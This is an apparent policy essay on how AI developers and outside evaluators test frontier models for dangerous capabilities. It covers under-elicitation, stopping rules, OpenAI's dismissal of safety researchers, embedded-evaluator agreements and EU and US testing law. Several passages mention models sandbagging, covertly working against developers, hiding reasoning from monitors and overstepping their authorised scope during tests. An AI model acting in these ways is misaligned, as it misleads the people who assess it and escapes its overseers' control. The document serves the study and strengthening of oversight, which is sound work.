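The simplest change is a separate reporting line, so that a tester's pay and promotion depend on someone who isn't responsible for the launch. OpenAI's research leaders on dangerous capabilities partly have this, since they report to the head of safety. But the company moved safety back into its research organisation in July 2026, so they and the people building the models probably share a manager not far above the head of safety. In any company, both groups ultimately report to the chief executive unless one reports to the board.

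In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett argues that AI developers should have an internal audit department that reports to the board. Many large companies have one. It examines whether the company's risk management works, and it is independent of senior managers and reports to the directors, usually to their audit committee. Schuett thinks it could find practices that don't work, give an AI developer's board a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also writes that it slows work down, can come under the influence of senior managers, and depends on its auditors' ability to recognise bad practices.

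The last of these matters most for elicitation. An auditor with no training in machine learning could compare the plan for a test with what the team did, and ask why the team fine-tuned for two weeks instead of the planned four. This alone would be useful, since a record of that kind would be the best evidence of motive. But judging whether four weeks was a sensible plan takes someone who has fine-tuned models, and the 737 MAX shows the danger of reviewers who complete every step without understanding the product. An audit department at an AI developer would therefore need to hire or borrow some of the company's better engineers, who would rather be building models and may hope to return to that work.

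Fixing thresholds in advance wouldn't stop a team from ending its training at a convenient moment, so the company would have to fix the stopping point too. Suppose its rule is that fine-tuning continues until the score is rising by less than two points a week. In the earlier invented example of early stopping, the first model's score follows 60 − 30·exp(−t/3), which rises at a rate of

10·exp(−t/3)

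points a week. The rate falls to two when t = 3·ln 5, or about 4.8 weeks. By then the score is 54, which is above the threshold of 50. The other model's score follows 47 − 17·exp(−t), and its rate falls to two after about 2.1 weeks, at a score of 45. Compared with stopping at two weeks, the rule adds nearly three weeks of training for the model that turns out to be dangerous and about one day for the model that doesn't.

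Real scores are noisier than this. They may also stay flat for weeks and then jump when somebody fixes a bug or finds better training examples, and no stopping rule can make a team look for those improvements. A company might get a more thorough search by giving the model to a second internal team and paying that team for every point it adds to the first team's score. The second team would then have good reason to look for whatever the first had missed.

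The bonus would have to outweigh the team's other financial interests. Suppose five people share $10,000 for each point they add. Raising the first model's score from 44.6 to 54 would earn each of them about $19,000. But if each also holds $3 million in shares, and the higher score delays the release and lowers the share price by 1%, each would lose $30,000. These figures are invented, but employees of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may well hold more than $3 million in shares. The company could pay a larger bonus, or pay this team entirely in cash.

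People paid for each point they add to the score may also raise it without revealing anything about the model, by training the model on the test's own questions or repeating the test until they get a lucky run. The company could prevent most of this by measuring the result on private tasks and averaging over a fixed number of runs. It would also have to guarantee the second team's time and computing power, because an executive who wanted a low score could otherwise give the team only three days.

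### When internal checks worked and when they didn't

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it published a list of ways it had fallen short of the previous version in that version's first year. It had completed one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to some provisional tests. It had also run some tests without standard techniques, such as written reasoning or choosing the best of several answers, and thought that using them might have raised the scores slightly. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most, partly because its models were still far enough below the thresholds.

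Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the list, since outsiders could hardly have compiled it. The most serious item is the missing techniques, which were well known at the time, yet reviewers had apparently approved the tests without them. The estimate that the effect was slight also comes from Anthropic, which ran the weak test. It may well be right, but leaving out written reasoning and tools made far more than a slight difference in Meta's hacking tests. Anyone can check whether a test missed its deadline, but under-elicitation usually shows up only if somebody repeats the test properly.

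OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of internal tests stopping a release. The company had planned to release the model to the public in October 2026, but in late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during internal tests. OpenAI held back a finished product in a close race, which shows that it does not always put its schedule first.

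But those tests measured alignment, meaning whether a model does what its users and developers intend, rather than capability. When a model oversteps its instructions, testers can record what happened and show it to the leadership, but if they fail to elicit a capability, they see only a low score, which gives no one a reason to act. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could also expect another incident to hurt it badly, so λ, its share of the harm in the stopping rule, had gone up. The decision is therefore good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch when the company fears the consequences, but little evidence that anyone at OpenAI would insist on another month of fine-tuning after a reassuring score.

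### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently.

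OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it has not said publicly what they were.

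Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, which he describes as his job. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

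*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated by Hindustan Times, reports that the news site The Information published details of a technique behind the Astra model on 1 September, and that OpenAI then began looking for the source. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and whom METR had hired to help analyse the records of the attack. The investigators examined the employees' personal phones and found that some had used the app Signal to send Greenblatt messages set to disappear. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information, and all three employees deny sharing OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside.

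The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company may reasonably forbid staff to discuss unreleased models on an unapproved app with disappearing messages, even with someone working for its own evaluator. So OpenAI could have punished a breach of its information rules, and Korbak could still be right that it dismissed him for how he talked to METR. The disagreement is then about how serious the breach was and whether OpenAI would have overlooked it in someone less outspoken. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI, and Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

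Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. OpenAI may hold evidence that it can't properly release, and the former employees describe their own conduct favorably. OpenAI's claim of a further breach would be more persuasive if it had told the three what the breach was. They say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups.

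The three were concerned about the pace of development, the access given to outside evaluators, and new model designs that might hide more of a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. Nothing in these reports suggests that they had objected to weak elicitation, but their dismissals may still affect capability testing by making other employees less willing to speak up. Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is one side's account, but it is easy to believe, since staff who don't know which conversation led to the dismissals will probably have fewer such conversations. An engineer who thinks a test ended too early, and who can't persuade the Safety Advisory Group, may be less willing to mention it to an outside evaluator.

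Clear rules would remove much of this problem whichever account is true. In their open letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it, and he regards clear and good rules as an early test of its sincerity.

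Such rules would need to state that testers may tell an approved evaluator how long they trained a model, what planned work they skipped, and whether they think a longer run would have raised the score. None of this requires them to reveal how the model is built. Whistleblower law may protect some of these conversations, but a tester would rather know beforehand that a conversation is allowed than have to defend it afterwards. Anonymous reports to the board would be safer still in a large company, but perhaps not in a fine-tuning team of five, where everyone would know who had wanted more time.

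## Outside evaluators and what makes them independent

Outside testers have no launch date to meet and usually own no shares that would lose value if they found a dangerous ability. But so far developers have mostly decided which outsiders can test a model, for how long and with what tools, and they often pay these testers and approve what they publish. Testers with too little time or inadequate tools can miss a dangerous ability that the developer also missed, and their low score then makes the developer's low score look better supported than it is.

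### Four arrangements compared

Outsiders often run their own tests on a near-final model in the days or weeks before its release. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of hacking, laboratory planning and long autonomous tasks, among other things. In a methods review, outsiders examine the developer's procedure without running the tests themselves, as METR did for gpt-oss. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, test models with their own staff. Embedded evaluators work inside the company.

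An evaluator usually needs to fine-tune a model to find out whether the developer stopped fine-tuning too soon. OpenAI let GPT-5's biology and hacking testers use versions with and without safety measures, and it let several other organisations read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal sandbagging. But OpenAI does not list fine-tuning among the kinds of access it gives. Its testers could presumably find an ability that better prompts or tools reveal, but not one that only training brings out, like the hidden coding skill in *The Elicitation Game*.

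A methods review, like the one for gpt-oss, can't show what capabilities longer training would have added, but OpenAI hopes to use such reviews wherever outsiders can't practically run the tests themselves. If it does, outsiders will mostly run the tests that don't depend on training and read about the rest.

A government institute may come closest to matching a developer's resources. The UK institute's researchers helped run the study that gave models up to 100 million tokens for a single simulated attack. A publicly funded institute also doesn't need a developer's fees. OpenAI names both institutes as partners but doesn't describe the terms of the partnerships. Unless a law lets an institute test a model, it too needs the developer's consent, and its government may be seeking investment from the same companies.

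Short testing periods limit what any of these evaluators can do. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time with o3 than with the earlier o1 and wrote that it expected higher scores "with more elicitation effort". OpenAI denied compromising on safety. It also told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that o3's outside testers had received early checkpoints as well as launch candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). Both accounts can be true, because testers can receive an early checkpoint and still have too little time to use it.

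Outsiders who test a near-final model for OpenAI use their own methods, so they have a fair amount of freedom over how to test. But if OpenAI has asked a tester that specialises in hacking about hacking, the tester can't decide to look at biology instead. The gpt-oss reviewers had less freedom over how to test, because of OpenAI's 14-day limit on proposals.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result. This rules out the most direct form of influence, but an evaluator may still hope to be hired again, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

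Even an unpaid evaluator may depend on the next invitation. Suppose a developer invites an evaluator back after each assessment with probability r. The evaluator can then expect

r/(1 − r)

further assessments. If r is 90%, that is nine. If one embarrassing report lowers r to 60%, it is one and a half. The developer need not threaten anyone for the evaluator to notice the difference. This cost also falls on the evaluator whether or not it takes money, so refusing payment doesn't remove it.

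Whether anyone else learns that an outside evaluator disagrees with a developer depends on the evaluator's right to publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 let evaluators publish non-commercial research only with OpenAI's written approval. They also made all output from unreleased models confidential, along with the contract's terms. If an evaluator got a much higher danger score from an early checkpoint than OpenAI did, it would need OpenAI's permission to publish that score before release or to explain which terms had limited its work. It could repeat the test on the public version after release, but by then the score could no longer affect the decision to release the model.

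### The turn to embedded evaluators

Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. These arguments mainly concern losing control of a model. The case for embedding evaluators is a little different when the worry is under-elicitation. An embedded evaluator could start before the final model exists, use the developer's training system, and see when and why each fine-tuning run ended.

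In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reported in November that the idea began at Anthropic but OpenAI seemed to be the first company to act on it.

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites it as an example of outside evaluators already informing the public, and treats such work as predating the new embedded programmes. Anthropic had therefore let outsiders assess one of its most sensitive activities, but this is weak evidence that it had fulfilled the broader pledge.

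METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on an exercise in which testers had already worked inside a developer, playing the attacker. The companies that took part in the wider assessment gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and METR wrote each company a private report. METR designed the assessment to recur periodically rather than before each release, so no launch date determines how long it lasts. But the companies had to approve any non-public information METR disclosed, which limited what outsiders could learn.

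OpenAI published its expectations of outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they consisted of four areas to assess and seven principles, which included time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay makes more sense for a flaw that attackers could use than for a finding that the company tested too weakly, unless the company postpones the release while it tests again.

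### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies how AI models work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

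| Assessor | Subject | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and code, monitoring records, approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints from that run, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
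| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, selected internal tests, records of earlier runs |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal models and systems |

Apollo Research has the longest stated period: six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027. Both periods are much longer than the few days that some testers reportedly had with o3, but an assessor can still run short of time if it must first learn how OpenAI's systems work.

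The assessors have some freedom to choose their questions. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. Apollo Research has four agreed claims to examine. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's refusals, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so OpenAI has to consider how each refusal will look.

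UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide information merely because it is unfavourable. These exceptions are reasonable in principle, but a company could describe almost any record of how it trains its models as intellectual property. The details of an evaluation fine-tuning run would be an obvious example.

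OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to, although Apollo can suggest people. If another employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reports. An engineer who wanted to say that a test had ended too early could therefore hardly do so confidentially, which matters a good deal after the dismissals described in the previous section.

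Apollo cannot automatically publish what an approved employee says. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo explaining that it must either establish the fact independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. If OpenAI declines to give the statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then learn that information was missing, but perhaps not what it was, for example that a particular team had wanted another month.

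OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals weaken its case. Transluce also has editorial control, but it cannot publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes directly to the committee. The committee can halt a release, so even an unpublished finding could have consequences.

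These terms improve on the 2025 contract excerpts in at least one way, because Apollo and Transluce can both describe the conditions they worked under, whereas the excerpts made the contract itself confidential. Readers can therefore discount a reassuring conclusion when the assessors could not examine something important, although this openness doesn't give the assessors any more access.

Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers their computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the programme's rules also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

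Goodfire is the hardest to call independent. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers and is meant to help them improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might still sell to OpenAI one day, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

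### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Critics told NPR that the whole programme fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

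The Slack complaint is especially relevant to weak testing, because assessors who see only the finished test and its transcripts would miss any messages about why the team stopped testing. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep unrelated messages private, but it could let assessors search the discussions of a particular test.

Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed safety researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He has a dispute with OpenAI, but he knows from working with METR what outside evaluators need. Mowshowitz also thinks the agreements fall short of the promise, but he welcomes them because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody had forced it to act.

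Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the different terms given to each assessor and OpenAI's control over what they examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but its main evidence comes from the announcements. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Ideally, METR had wanted evaluators to have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

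OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment. These answers are a plausible defence of a pilot with a narrow subject, but they do less to justify calling the access employee-like, since employees can normally talk to a colleague without the company's help.

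For the question of under-elicitation, the larger limitation is what the assessments cover. OpenAI says the first ones focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR can run "elicitation experiments", but these are meant to bring out misaligned behaviour, such as a model deceiving its users. From OpenAI's and the assessors' descriptions, none of the four projects appears to include fine-tuning a model to see how much it could help someone make a weapon or attack a network.

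The projects could still help indirectly. Apollo Research's findings on whether models hide their intentions could help capability testers judge how likely sandbagging is as the cause of a low score. Outsiders with access to training records could also check whether a developer had trained a model to do well on a particular test. According to TecnoAndroid, John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, made this point about tests of whether models resist being shut down. A similar search could find training meant to make a model fail biology questions, but it would not show what another month of evaluation fine-tuning would have achieved.

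### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Before OpenAI announced its agreements, outside evaluators had tried to set terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on 18 September, which more than 100 people signed. Among them were the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to accept at least five conditions:

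- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. No AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them anything that depends on their findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Companies can redact only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security, through a process with a time limit.
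- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators get the same relevant systems, data and tools as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

The last condition would help most against under-elicitation. OpenAI's own testers could fine-tune gpt-oss, so an evaluator with equivalent access could fine-tune the next model. The November agreements don't meet this condition. They come closer to meeting the conditions on openness about terms and, in Transluce's case, contact with the board. The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models goes further than the redactions the signatories would accept.

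The signatories let the company choose its evaluators but ask it to pick independent ones. Protection from retaliation might cover a company's refusal to invite an evaluator back. But a company can have many legitimate reasons to stop using an evaluator, such as wanting different expertise, so it would be hard to prove that the real reason was an unfavourable report.

The letter also recommends AEF-1, the forum's standard for outside evaluations, which includes a checklist of the conditions under which an evaluator worked. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its report on OpenAI, and METR and SecureBio have also begun using it. The standard addresses part of the complaint in *Audit Cards*, which proposed that every evaluation come with a standard record of who carried it out and on what terms. Before relying on a low score, a reader with such a record can at least see whether the evaluator had, for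 example, only two weeks and no fine-tuning access.

### Evaluators' own conflicts

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman questions whether the forum's members are independent enough to set the standard. He traces money from wealthy investors in AI companies to charities, and from those charities to evaluators. He also describes staff who moved between the companies, charities and evaluators. He compares this with an oil company's investors paying, through a charity, for the people who check the company's pollution.

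Under METR's own policy, the test of a conflict is whether a reasonable outsider who knew its full details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks the links between donors and companies would have that effect. He expects others to reply that some donors have transferred their stakes to charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, but he says the structure matters more than any individual's intentions.

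The financial link should be disclosed, but it gives less reason to expect low danger scores than Bak-Coleman's comparison suggests. A donor with shares in an AI company might gain from a reassuring report. But many of these charities fund evaluators because they think AI is dangerous, and an alarming finding could make them more willing to give. The donors' influence might therefore push an evaluator toward either lower or higher danger scores.

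In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's employment question covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It misses people who have just left the developer, recently advised it or are considering a job offer from it. Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier interests, and one that he cites asks about the previous 48 months.

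Bak-Coleman gives an example from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody was working for both organisations. He cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR appears to have revealed the discussions even though the question did not require it. That is to METR's credit, but it also confirms that the question was too narrow, because a less open evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the discussions.

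A prospective job creates a more direct conflict of interest than a distant donor does, because the offer would come from the company being tested. An evaluator who could earn several times their salary at the developer may be reluctant to spend weeks looking for results it would not welcome. The prospect of a job need not make the evaluator lenient, since the company might admire someone who finds what its own staff missed. But the evaluator cannot know in advance how the company will react, and readers cannot judge how the prospect affected the evaluation.

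Bak-Coleman also finds that AEF-1 prohibits the company under test from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly prohibit the company's competitors from doing so, though it requires disclosure of their shareholdings. He notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 and that Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, but he does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A competitor that controlled an evaluator might want a high danger score to delay its rival, whereas the developer would benefit from a low score.

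His objection about future access is the hardest to answer. An evaluator may fear that the company will not invite it back after a harsh report. More disclosure under AEF-1 cannot remove that fear, because everyone already knows that the evaluator wants to be invited back. The remedy would have to change who decides on future access.

Some people involved with the forum answered Bak-Coleman's first article by pointing him to AEF-1, and he explained in his second article why the standard did not satisfy him. The forum could easily close several of the gaps by asking about the previous four years and about job discussions, and by barring people with such ties to a company from work on it. But many of the people who know how to fine-tune a frontier model learned it at an AI company, so a strict rule that excluded all of them might leave evaluators less able to find what a developer missed.

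### When the evaluator also falls short

An independent evaluator isn't necessarily a skilled one. Irregular, an outside evaluator, got less alarming hacking results for both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra than OpenAI did. The tests differed, so the results don't directly compare the two evaluators' skill, but they show that outside tests don't always produce more worrying results than a developer's own.

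The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a lack of time can have the same effect. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit two days on site, and they ended up with six in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or lacked important details. The investigators were studying records of an attack, not trying to raise a capability score, but evaluators with only a few days to review a model's transcripts could easily overlook a broken tool or a promising line of attack.

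An evaluator with good access could still support the wrong verdict if it works more slowly than the developer. In the earlier invented example of early stopping, the first model passes the threshold of 50 after about 3.3 weeks of fine-tuning, but the developer stops after two weeks, at about 45. An equally capable evaluator with six weeks, the length of Transluce's pilot, would reach 55.9 and reverse the verdict. An evaluator with fewer computers and less experience that progresses half as fast would reach only 49.0 in six weeks, the score the developer would reach in three. It would report that the model is below the threshold, even though it had tried for three times as long as the developer. An evaluator without fine-tuning access would stay at about 30 however long it had.

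Two low scores can also be less reassuring than they look. In the earlier example, a clean result on a weak test that misses 60% of crossings left a 20% chance that the model had crossed the threshold. A clean result on a second test that misses just as many, but for unrelated reasons, would lower that chance to about 13%. But if the outside evaluator has the same weak tools as the developer, its test may miss the same crossings, which would leave the chance at 20%. So an outside test is most useful when the evaluator can try something the developer didn't.

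An embedded evaluator that lacks skill or computing power could borrow the developer's training system and engineers while keeping control of the plan. The developer's staff would run the training, and the evaluator would choose the examples and decide when to stop. An engineer with shares in the company might not volunteer the best idea, but the evaluator could check for this by comparing the result with what the same engineers achieve on commercial projects.

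### Which terms address the conflict of interest

Longer access, earlier checkpoints and more computing power mainly help a developer that wants an accurate result but is short of time before a launch. METR's periodic assessments help for the same reason, because they don't have to be finished before a particular product is released. A developer that would prefer a low capability score can provide all of this and still choose an evaluator it expects to be lenient, or prevent the evaluator from fine-tuning the model.

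Because of this conflict of interest, the terms of an evaluator's appointment should limit the developer's influence. The most important is probably a fixed appointment covering several models, which the developer can end only for serious misconduct. In the example above, an evaluator guaranteed ten assessments would not lose any of them by publishing an embarrassing result in the first. Towards the end, it would again have a reason to please the developer to win a renewal, unless someone else chose the next evaluator. Paying evaluators from a pool would also reduce the developer's influence, though it would make little difference to an evaluator that takes no fee and mostly wants access.

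The evaluator's terms need to let it publish its score, the threshold it used and the amount of elicitation, even for a model that the company has not released. If some of this is too dangerous to publish, the full version could go to a board committee with the power to stop the release, as Transluce's full version will. The company could still ask to remove trade secrets, but someone outside the company should settle disputes about what counts as one. The terms should also include rules on job offers, which affect what the evaluator wants to find, and on confidential conversations with staff, which affect what it hears about.

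Fine-tuning access doesn't remove release pressure or a conflict of interest, but without it, a more independent evaluator working under the other terms may only get the same low score. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with broader access in early 2027, though still for alignment tests. It would be informative to add one capability test to an embedded programme, in which the evaluator would take a model that OpenAI had judged to be below a threshold, train it on OpenAI's system for longer than OpenAI had, and publish how much the score rose.

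## Legal duties and public funding for independent tests

The agreements described in the previous section are voluntary, so a developer can refuse the terms that outside evaluators ask for. A law could require strong tests, but most laws in this area instead require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which achieves little if the framework is vague about testing. The European Union has gone further by setting a standard for the tests themselves.

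### Testing duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Developers that sign it must use elicitation that is at least state of the art, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. They must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging, for example by fine-tuning the model or giving it better tools and more computing power. Their elicitation must at least match what people who might misuse the model could achieve.

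That requirement is close to the condition for an upper-bound claim, and it is stricter than a promise to use certain techniques. But the developer also writes the misuse scenarios, so it partly decides how strong an attacker it must match. For example, the attacker OpenAI chose for the gpt-oss study excluded better-funded groups such as a biology start-up.

Under the code, testers should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs and re-runs, and engineers to fix bugs or refusals that lower the score. They should have enough time as well, and the code gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods.

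Twenty business days is four weeks. In the earlier invented example of early stopping, a developer that fine-tuned its model for all four weeks would reach a score of 52.1 and find that the model had passed the threshold of 50. But the 20 days also have to cover designing the tests, debugging them and analysing the results. If that work took a week, the developer would have only three weeks for fine-tuning, reach a score of 49.0 and report that the model was below the threshold.

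The figure is also an example rather than a fixed minimum. Under the stopping rule, a developer continues testing if p(λH − C) > d. With a fixed minimum, it could not release the model before the period ended, so another week of testing within the period would cause no delay and d would be zero. That would remove release pressure during the period, but a developer that would lose from a positive finding could still run weak tests until the period ended unless somebody checked how hard it was testing.

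### When a developer may skip outside evaluators

Signatories must normally also have outside evaluators test the model, and give them adequate access, time and computing power. These evaluators must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. The code doesn't specify how large a fee creates financial dependence, so it is unclear whether a small evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer would qualify. The code forbids developers to store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which helps keep test questions private.

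A developer may skip outside evaluators if the new model is similar to one it already considers safe. The new model must score no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. This exemption relies on the developer's own scores, so a weak quick test could exempt a model from the stronger test that would have exposed the quick test's weakness. The code limits this risk by requiring that the older model either was on the market before the code came out or went through the full assessment itself. A company therefore can't exempt a long series of models by comparing each one with the last.

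A developer is also excused if it looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable given the shortage of evaluators, but a developer that does not want an evaluator has little reason to offer attractive terms.

### What the EU can enforce

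The AI Act is binding, but the code is voluntary, as the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter say in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that does not adhere to the code must show by other means that it complies with the Act. A company could therefore reject the 20 days and still have to justify its testing.

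According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now request information, demand access to models or have them recalled. It is not yet known to have used these powers in response to a weak capability test.

The European Commission's AI Office should be able to get better evidence than outsiders have had. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and track the key decisions in their risk assessments, and the Office can ask for both. Those records might show whether a team dropped two weeks of planned fine-tuning after seeing a low score. The public gets only a summary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared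 eight developers with the code's elicitation standard and recorded details such as flexible token limits in hacking tests. These details show readers which techniques a company reported, but not whether its effort matched an attacker's.

### Audits under US state laws

Illinois, California and New York all have laws on the most capable AI models, but only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

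| Law | Outside audit | Would an auditor judge elicitation? | Staff who report a weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | Mainly by comparing it with the company's own promises | Protected if they report to certain authorities or managers |
| California SB 53 | Not required | No auditor | Protected if they report serious risks, and can sue over retaliation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary | Possibly, depending on what the company commissions | Not the subject of these laws |
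| New York RAISE Act | Not required | No auditor | No protection in the act |

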